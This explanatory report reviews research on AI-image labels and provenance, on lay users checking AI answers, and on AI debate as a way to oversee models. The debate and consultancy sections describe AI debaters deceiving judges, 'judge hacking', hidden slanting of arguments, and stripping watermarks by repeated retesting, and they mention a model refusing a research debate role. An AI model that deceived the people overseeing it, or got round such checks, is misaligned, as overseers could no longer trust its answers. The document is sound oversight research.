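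The audit did not test whether platforms preserve the credentials of real photographs, such as the newspaper's picture of the flood, but there is some second-hand evidence. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's overview, cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms took in signed files automatically, partly because older publishing systems strip the data. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* reports that participants at an event in June found C2PA hard to implement because it affects every stage between the camera and the reader.

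### Labels that raise trust

Even a label that survives can help only if people interpret it correctly. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran the largest experiment on Content Credentials, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026). They recruited 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Each participant saw six previews of news articles with pictures, three from one of their country's most trusted outlets and three from a less trusted one. In the UK, these were BBC News and The Sun.

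Some participants saw no credential under the pictures, and some saw only the logo. Others saw details such as the source, date and place, and a fourth group also saw a statement about verification and a specific description of the edits. Participants rated their trust in the outlet, the credibility of its pictures and how clear the pictures' origins were, all on seven-point scales. The table gives the average change compared with no credential.

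| What participants saw | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of the pictures | Clarity about their origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full record | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

More detail produced more trust in all three countries, although the logo alone made no difference in the US. Trust rose slightly more for the less trusted outlets than for the trusted ones. The half-point gain is modest, though large for a few lines of small text under a picture.

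Trattner and colleagues see this as a way for news organisations to win back trust. But they deliberately left AI pictures out of the experiment, so participants had no fakes to reject. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label helps people tell real pictures from fakes or makes them believe any picture, since either effect would raise trust.

The study's design makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. When information about a picture was not public, the researchers filled it in, and they used standard placeholder text for the edits. Participants had no way to tell. The credibility score also combined ratings of how accurate, fair and unbiased the outlet's pictures were, but a record of when and where someone took a photograph is no evidence that the outlet chose it fairly. People seem to have responded to the presence of detail, which a dishonest outlet can supply just as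 easily.

An earlier experiment did include deceptive material. According to Trattner and colleagues, Feng and colleagues tested C2PA labels on social media posts in 2023 and found that the labels helped people recognise manipulated content but also lowered trust in credible sources.

### Labels that lower it

Labels on AI pictures have the opposite purpose, which is to make people more wary. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) tested whether these labels help people spot false claims. In April 2025 they showed 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a caption, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. The claims were true or false and the pictures were human-made or AI-generated, with six posts for each combination. Most of the posts came from fact-checking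 websites. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true.

One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI picture. For another group, the label was missing from one-third of the AI pictures and wrongly placed on one-third of the human-made ones.

The labels helped participants reject false claims, as lawmakers hope they will, but only slightly. Participants who saw no labels rejected 82.1% of the false claims that came with AI pictures, compared with 84.9% for the two groups that saw labels combined.

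The same labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, such as a real photograph from a different event. Calculated from the published averages, the share of these claims that participants rejected was about 62% without labels and about 59% with them. People apparently took the absence of an AI label as a sign that the claim was true. Participants believed 28% of all false claims with or without labels, so the increase in belief for human-made pictures roughly offset the decrease for AI-made ones.

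Labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, participants who saw labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who did not. The difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels certainly did not improve people's judgment in general.

Participants had confused where the picture came from with whether the claim was true. The instructions made this easy, since they asked people to look for false claims and then told them that the platform flagged AI images. Someone scrolling through a real feed has a different task and usually sees far fewer fakes. But the confusion is natural, and an icon with only the letters "AI" does little to prevent it.

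The third group came closest to what people experience online. Two thirds of its AI pictures had labels, the same share as on LinkedIn and Pinterest in Indicator's audit. This group believed more of the false claims with AI pictures than the group that saw accurate labels. Incomplete labeling can thus make unlabeled fakes more believable. One of the 18 people in the researchers' earlier discussion groups had worried that people would "blindly trust" anything without a tag. Some others in those groups were surprised to learn that a screenshot removes the data many labels depend on.

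Of the participants who had seen the labels, 76% still wanted them on real platforms and 14% did not. They had no way of seeing how little the labels had helped them, just as the people in the Oxford trial who would have recommended the chatbot to their friends could not see how little it had helped.

Critics have started to warn about this misplaced confidence. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) argues that marks may leave people worse off by making them too confident in anything labelled as genuine. The research organisation RAND makes a related case in *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, which Rubinlake cites for its warning against expecting too much of these systems. The experiments give the critics some support. People trusted an outlet more because of details they couldn't check, and trusted a claim more because nothing flagged the picture.

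Neither experiment tested the fuller display that Young and colleagues propose, with the original picture beside the edited one, or gave participants a plain explanation of what a label does not cover. A label that read "AI made this picture; nobody has checked the caption" might cause less confusion, and would be easy to test.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty covers text as well as pictures, sound and video. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Young and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

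The Act separately requires organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to tell people that it is artificial. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A Code of Practice from June 2026 sets out how companies can comply and includes icons for visible labels. Guidelines on Article 50 followed in July.

Shared icons should make labels easier to recognise. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups wanted consistent rules across platforms and countries, and Young and colleagues also recommend a standard mark. But anyone can copy an icon onto a real photograph or crop it out of a fake, so a visible mark is easier to forge than a signed record. Participants in the experiment seem to have thought the label indicated whether a picture supports the claim beside it, but the law does not require companies to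 disclose that.

The Act obliges companies to add marks as far as is technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act uses the same qualification but asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues object that no current method achieves this. In the timetable they set out in January 2026, California's rules arrive in stages:

| From | Who | Main duties |
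|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Add a hidden disclosure to AI content, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Offer users the option of adding provenance data |

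The duty on platforms could matter most to ordinary viewers because it applies at the stage where records now disappear. If it had applied in March, Instagram could hardly have left 90 of 105 AI images unlabeled. The duty also covers data from cameras, so the newspaper's credential would be more likely to reach the reader.

Young and colleagues warn that California defines that data broadly enough to include anything that follows a widely adopted standard. The ordinary date and location fields in a photograph follow one, although anyone can edit them and nobody signs them. If platforms display those fields beside properly signed records, an attacker can make a false date appear as part of the picture's history just by editing the field. An attacker can also exploit the public detection tools by altering a picture and retesting it until the watermark no longer registers. Young and colleagues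 therefore recommend safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before a company opens its detector to everyone.

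## Non-experts checking an AI's answers with AI help

A person who asks a chatbot whether a contract is binding needs to know whether the answer is right. The chatbot might help them check by explaining its reasoning, answering follow-up questions, criticising its own answer or suggesting what to look up. One way to test such help is sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do and experts score how well they do.

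### Sandwiching and its first test

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, with medical advice from GPT-3 as an example. The model had memorised far more medical research than any one doctor, along with much outdated and mistaken material. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get only good advice from it without consulting a doctor or a medical book. They might accept only the answers it gave consistently. Doctors would score the results only at the end, because the non-experts represent everyone in a future where AI systems have more knowledge than any expert.

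*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

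| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either the model or they did alone. They also found sensible ways to question it. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it. On the exams, some asked for definitions before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

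The figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten but excluded one from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real users don't get to see. Even when the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

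### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the conversations and found that participants sent the model more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a second set of conversations with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

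A person who follows that rule can score higher than either the person or the model would alone, even if nobody notices a mistake by the model. For example, on a test of 100 questions with four options each, a person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of those right by luck. An older model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. A better model correctly answers all 40 questions the person knows and 90% of the rest.

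| | 40 questions the person knows | 60 the person doesn't | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Older model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Person with older model | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Better model alone | 40 | 54 | 94 |
| Person with better model | 40 | 54 | 94 |

With the older model, the person gains 16 points over the model alone and still accepts all 24 of its wrong answers on the questions they couldn't judge. With the better model the gain is gone, and the person accepts all six remaining errors. In general, if people think they know a share k of the answers and are right about those with probability r, and the model is right about the same questions with probability a, the gain over the model alone is

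k(r − a).

Once the model is more reliable than people are on the subjects they know best, people who answer for themselves get fewer questions right than they would by accepting the model's answers.

The rule also gives a score very close to the real one. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know about 43% of them. If they instead defer on the rest to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and good prompting could improve its answers.

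The message counts are also inconclusive, because people ask more about hard questions, and asking may have helped even though they still did worse on those than on easy ones. On the stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success. Participants had not read the stories before, so they knew little about them, but they did have the text. That half of the original finding still suggests that people can check an AI when they have something to check it against.

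To remove the effect of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with much harder questions, described in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper. Each of 192 people first answered four two-option questions unaided. They scored 55%, barely better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

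After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but missed it in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right. In 20 of those 72 successes, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from information it gave them.

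Half of the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Overall, they scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, a difference that was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, they did better than the rest specifically when the model was wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues let participants look things up in the main experiment, because a person with a real legal problem can do so. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and paid them $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had written or reworded them so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

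For each question, participants first marked on a slider how likely they thought each of the two answers was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted the slider. After about 20 minutes of online research without a chatbot, they adjusted it a final time.

Half of them also got research guidance that GPT-4 had written for that question. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 explained that the first means "cry" and the second "scream". Its guidance listed six things to look into, starting with the exact meaning of each word. It seems that such help could let a layperson answer an expert-level question with a dictionary.

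It made no difference overall.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 4 points |
| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every answer from GPT-4 | 75% | 0 |

After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers without checking them. Their scores were also close together, as one would expect if most of them largely accepted the same answers.

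Scores varied much more among the ten people who never saw an AI answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered the others' scores, but their results show that a layperson could find many of the answers online. The skill seems hard to pass on, since Recchia and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on records of how the two best researchers had worked, and it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

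Paying participants for right answers may have slightly changed the effect of the guidance. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without, and the difference was statistically significant. The other 39 could earn an extra $15 for each right answer and had somewhat different instructions, and for them the guidance made no difference. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the change in advance, so it is hard to say what caused the different results.

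### Surer of the wrong answer

On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, with or without guidance. It increased their confidence in the right answers more, so it helped somewhat. The guidance made people warier only of the right answers.

Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants had read a fluent argument for one answer before they opened a browser. Many then looked for evidence against that answer, found none and took that as support. One wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer", and came close to declaring it 100% certain. Another checked each point in the guidance to see whether it "aligned with AI". A third, who didn't know enough to judge a legal question, felt they had "no choice" but to lean towards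 the AI's answer because it was usually right.

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. How much depends on how likely the person was to find one if the answer was wrong. Goldman's ratio applies here too:

P(no contradiction found | answer right) / P(no contradiction found | answer wrong).

Suppose a layperson's research finds an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. Finding nothing is then about 1.2 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong (0.95/0.80), so someone who starts out 75% confident in the AI's answer should be 78% confident after finding nothing. For an expert who would spot 90% of wrong answers and also wrongly object to 5% of right ones, the ratio is 9.5, and finding nothing can reasonably raise their confidence from 75% to 97%. Laypeople go wrong when they treat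 their own search as if it were as informative as the expert's.

A small rise in confidence is therefore reasonable, even when the answer is wrong, and does not by itself prove that anyone was biased. The participants' explanations, in which they described checking whether their findings fitted the AI's answer instead of asking what would count against it, are better evidence of bias.

Poor guidance made this worse. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. A person could work carefully through the other suggestions and find nothing wrong. Newer models would probably write better guidance, but nobody seems to have rerun the experiment with one.

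Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only two simple kinds of help, on two-option questions, and that some participants may not have tried hard. They did not test multi-round debates, and they think the bias might be weaker where checking is easier or where the judges are experts.

As with doctors who review an AI's recommendations, one simple remedy would be for users to do their own research before looking at the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did worse when they saw an AI's answer before attempting the problem themselves. At the accuracy rates given here, 73% for the person and 75% for the AI, the two would agree on about 62% of two-option questions if their mistakes were independent, and 89% of the answers they agreed on would be right. The user could then take the other 38% to a lawyer or a doctor. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully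 independent, since both may rely on the same websites, but a user who reads the AI's answer first loses most of this benefit.

### Critiques, explanations and evidence

Another kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out what may be wrong with an answer. The person then has to judge one alleged mistake instead of the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested a critic called CriticGPT. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more of the real flaws also meant inventing more imaginary ones. An imaginary flaw does little harm in a booking website, but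 in a diagnosis it may lead someone to abandon good advice.

Splitting an argument into small steps does not always make it checkable. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The most familiar kind of help is an explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 80 people could judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be as misleading as possible. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw the claim with a short explanation by ChatGPT, which was given the same passages and reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

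| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People were as accurate overall with the explanation as with the passages, and took a minute and a half less. Their 74% accuracy was again below the 78% they would have scored by always agreeing with ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. Some said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and others said they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

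Si and colleagues also tried showing people two explanations, one arguing that a claim was true and one arguing that it was false. For the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, the opposing explanation objected that Neptune has 14 moons, which is obviously more than 13. Seeing both sides made people less inclined to trust a wrong explanation, but overall they did no better than people who had read only the passages. Showing the passages with a single explanation was also no better than showing the passages alone.

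Explanations also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against it produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the arguments for it.

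Evidence without a verdict seems to help most. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking to judge sentences that Gemini had written. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers then had different groups judge the 611 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lower, and showed each group different parts of its output. They compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

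Only the version with search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict improved overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64%, about the same as the 62% without help. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored up to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Warnings that the material could be misleading did not prevent this.

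With practice, the workers' unaided accuracy across the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The quotations then no longer helped them, and seeing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. An aid that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to people who have become good at the task.

These results fit Fok and Weld's 2024 argument, as Zhang and colleagues report it, that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. A quotation does this because the reader can open the page and compare. The table of questions that Ki and colleagues gave people checking translations worked in the same way. An explanation, however, often just gives the reader more claims to take on trust.

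The argument may also explain why web research helped so little in law and surgery. A reader can look up when a bridge opened, but a page about hearsay sets out a rule with several exceptions, and it takes a lawyer to decide whether one of them covers the case. One of Recchia's participants read about the exceptions, concluded that the evidence met several of them, and became more confident in a wrong answer.

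### The baseline to beat

Whether a new method looks successful can depend on what researchers compare it with. A common comparison is *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Assigning wrong answers this often gives researchers many of them to study and shows what might happen with an AI that deceives people.

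An ordinary chatbot argues for whatever answer it considers right. Researchers call this *open consultancy*, and lay users already have it. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, they can reach 75% accuracy by believing everything it tells them. A new method that brought lay judges to 70% would look impressive compared with a consultant that is wrong half the time, but most users would be better off without it. Whenever the models improve, a new method also needs higher accuracy to beat simply trusting the chatbot.

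Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a method beat open consultancy. They also cited Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the people were stronger.

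Jain and colleagues got better results than they would have by simply accepting whatever the AI decided. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. Where agreement was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. The remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences went to people, who were more accurate than the AI on those. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations. Several people voted on each of those 280 sentences, which isn't possible for someone checking alone. But anyone can ask a chatbot the same question in several fresh conversations and be more careful when the answers differ, though this will miss errors the model makes every time.

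The baseline also has a harder version. Recchia and colleagues explain that Roger, who coined the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had in mind an AI that developers train to make evaluators believe it. Such an AI could be much better at defending its mistakes than the AIs in these experiments, which had no special training in persuasion.

Overall accuracy is still an incomplete test. A user who believes every answer catches no errors but scores well when errors are rare, even if those errors are very harmful. A checking method that is less accurate than believing everything may still be useful if users can take the answers they doubt to an expert. In the preliminary experiment, people's final answers differed from the model's original answers in roughly 175 of 768 cases. If they had taken those cases to a lawyer or a surgeon instead of choosing the other option, they would have referred 23%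 of the questions and caught about 38% of the model's errors. That is better than referring questions at random, but they would still have believed 120 wrong answers.

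## AI debates judged by non-experts

In a debate, a second AI system tries to find the weak points in the first one's argument, so the person judging it doesn't have to find them alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems, which can be copies of the same model, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

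Irving and colleagues designed the game mainly for training. Once trained, a model could answer a user's question without a debate. Either way, the method works only if a judge who could not have answered the question can tell which debater is right. They hope that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", but treat this as a hypothesis to test.

### How a dispute narrows

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person choosing a holiday with advice from two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person could never have listed everything that bears on the choice, but can look up how long a passport takes.

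The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than going through all the arguments for each place, and each picks the reply most likely to win. If Alice suddenly proposed Hawaii, Bob should win, because Alice would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge lacks expertise. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that the library it uses (ready-made code from elsewhere) behaves differently than the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one on the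 live system.

The judge now only has to compare two version numbers. The piano teacher from the booking website could do that without reading any code, if told which screen to look at.

### What the mathematics promises

Suppose Alice says that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000 and Bob says they don't. Alice must give a subtotal for each half of the pile. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £50,000, and Bob picks the half whose subtotal he disputes. Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. After ten splits one receipt is left, and the judge looks at it.

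If Alice's total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every stage, so Bob can follow the error down to a single receipt. If the total is right, Alice can give true subtotals throughout, and the receipt will match her figure. In either case, the judge does ten additions and reads one receipt. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a number so large that nobody could check every candidate.

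They state the general result in terms of how hard problems are for a computer. Let H be a check that the judge can carry out in a manageable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If an AI supplies a solution x, the judge can settle any question of the form

∃x H(q, x),

which means that some solution passes the check. A sudoku is like this, hard to solve but easy to check. If Bob may then reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form

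∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

In principle, debate could let a judge of modest ability get right answers to questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Irving and colleagues' proof of this assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. They offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

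Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their version, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result Alice gave for that step, and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

log₂ s + 3

The number of *bits*, or single yes-or-no values, is 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. A proof also shows that for any question debate can efficiently settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The estimate is around 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

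Reading a bit is much easier than judging whether a scan shows a tumour, so reading 20 bits is not the same as making 20 human judgements. With so few checks, a single mistake can decide the debate. If the judge gets the last step wrong one time in ten, one debate in ten goes wrong, however good the rest was. A dishonest debater can raise that error rate by steering the dispute towards the kind of step that judges get wrong. Researchers call this *judge hacking*.

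### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can trace a wrong subtotal to a receipt only if he can tell which subtotal is wrong. Sometimes he knows there is a mistake but can't tell where it is. In 2020 Beth Barnes described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, after it had come up in experiments without anyone planning it.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime. Alice claims that it is, but it is actually the product of two large primes. They can both learn from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor. Alice therefore wins with an argument that both debaters know is wrong.

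The earlier *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This is safe but laborious, because in the programming example the coder would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the program works.

The 2025 paper changes Bob's job instead. Alice, now the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then name a subclaim for which Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim, until a person judges the last subclaim directly. The size of the error Alice finds determines the reward.

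For example, suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick the false one and had a one in ten chance of being right. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same thing one level down, it will be off by only about one point. Alice therefore earns almost nothing, and she can no longer win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

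Unfortunately, an honest Alice can lose in the same way. If an argument has ten steps and needs them all, Bob can put a small doubt on each, and together these may sink a correct conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have a chance of at most

ρε

of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. For a chain of ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, and it grows with the length of the chain. Now suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand. The method suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning.

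A true answer loses when every available argument for it is unstable, so the method stays sound but is no longer complete. Bob also must do more work than Alice, and the bound on his work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice must split claims into only a few pieces at a time. The main theorem in an early version of the paper had an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in July 2026.

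Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can leave the judge with a slanted view of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways and can choose among them. For example, a debater who has to show that a drug is safe could rely on true studies that also flatter one manufacturer. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can slant every statement slightly without affecting the verdict, and the hidden information carried by these slants adds up with every round.

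### Judges who could not see the text

The theorems assume a judge who makes no mistakes, so researchers also had to test debate with human judges. They needed judges who knew less than the debaters, so at first they let only the debaters read a short story.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe how research on debate developed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with human debaters who quoted from the story. Judges did better with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer.

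*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. After reading the debates, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither a debate nor the story the questions were about. This is the best reported result for human judges of AI debates.

Quotations probably explain much of this result, because debaters could support their claims with passages the judge knew were genuine. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first round. Irving and colleagues had warned that debate fails if debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal.

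But the judges were ignorant only because the researchers didn't let them read the story. They could have understood it if they had, whereas a patient who reads a medical paper may still not understand it. The 60% is also a low baseline for comparison, because a real user could ask a model that has read the story for its answer.

### Non-coders judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small trials in which New York University researchers tried to create a real gap in expertise. People who could not program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the code would produce. They judged both debates and consultancies, and could ask questions and search the web.

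| Debaters and questions | Right after a debate | Right after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, easier questions | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus, harder questions | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Only five people produced all the verdicts in each trial, so the differences are not meaningful. The researchers were more concerned about the high consultancy scores, because they wanted to know whether debate protects people from an AI that can fool them, and these models couldn't fool the judges. On one question, for example, the code counted sentences beginning with "I" and the input was "Hello world". The consultant assigned to the wrong answer failed to persuade the judge that the phrase met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense.

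Both wrong verdicts in the debates on easier questions concerned the same function. It looks like a function for converting numbers to another base, but it subtracts where it should divide. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222 instead of 22. To judge the answer correctly, a judge has to follow what the code does and ignore its apparent purpose, which is hard for someone who has never programmed.

The researchers stopped the project because they could not get suitable debaters. On easy questions, the models argued badly for wrong answers, and Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On hard questions, the models arguing for the right answer made too many mistakes. The judges hardly used the search engine, and some searched for the name of a variable, not realising that the programmer had made it up. The researchers did not count the project as evidence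 against debate, but it suggests that a layperson may need help even to find the fact that would settle a dispute.

### Debates about facts that people could have known

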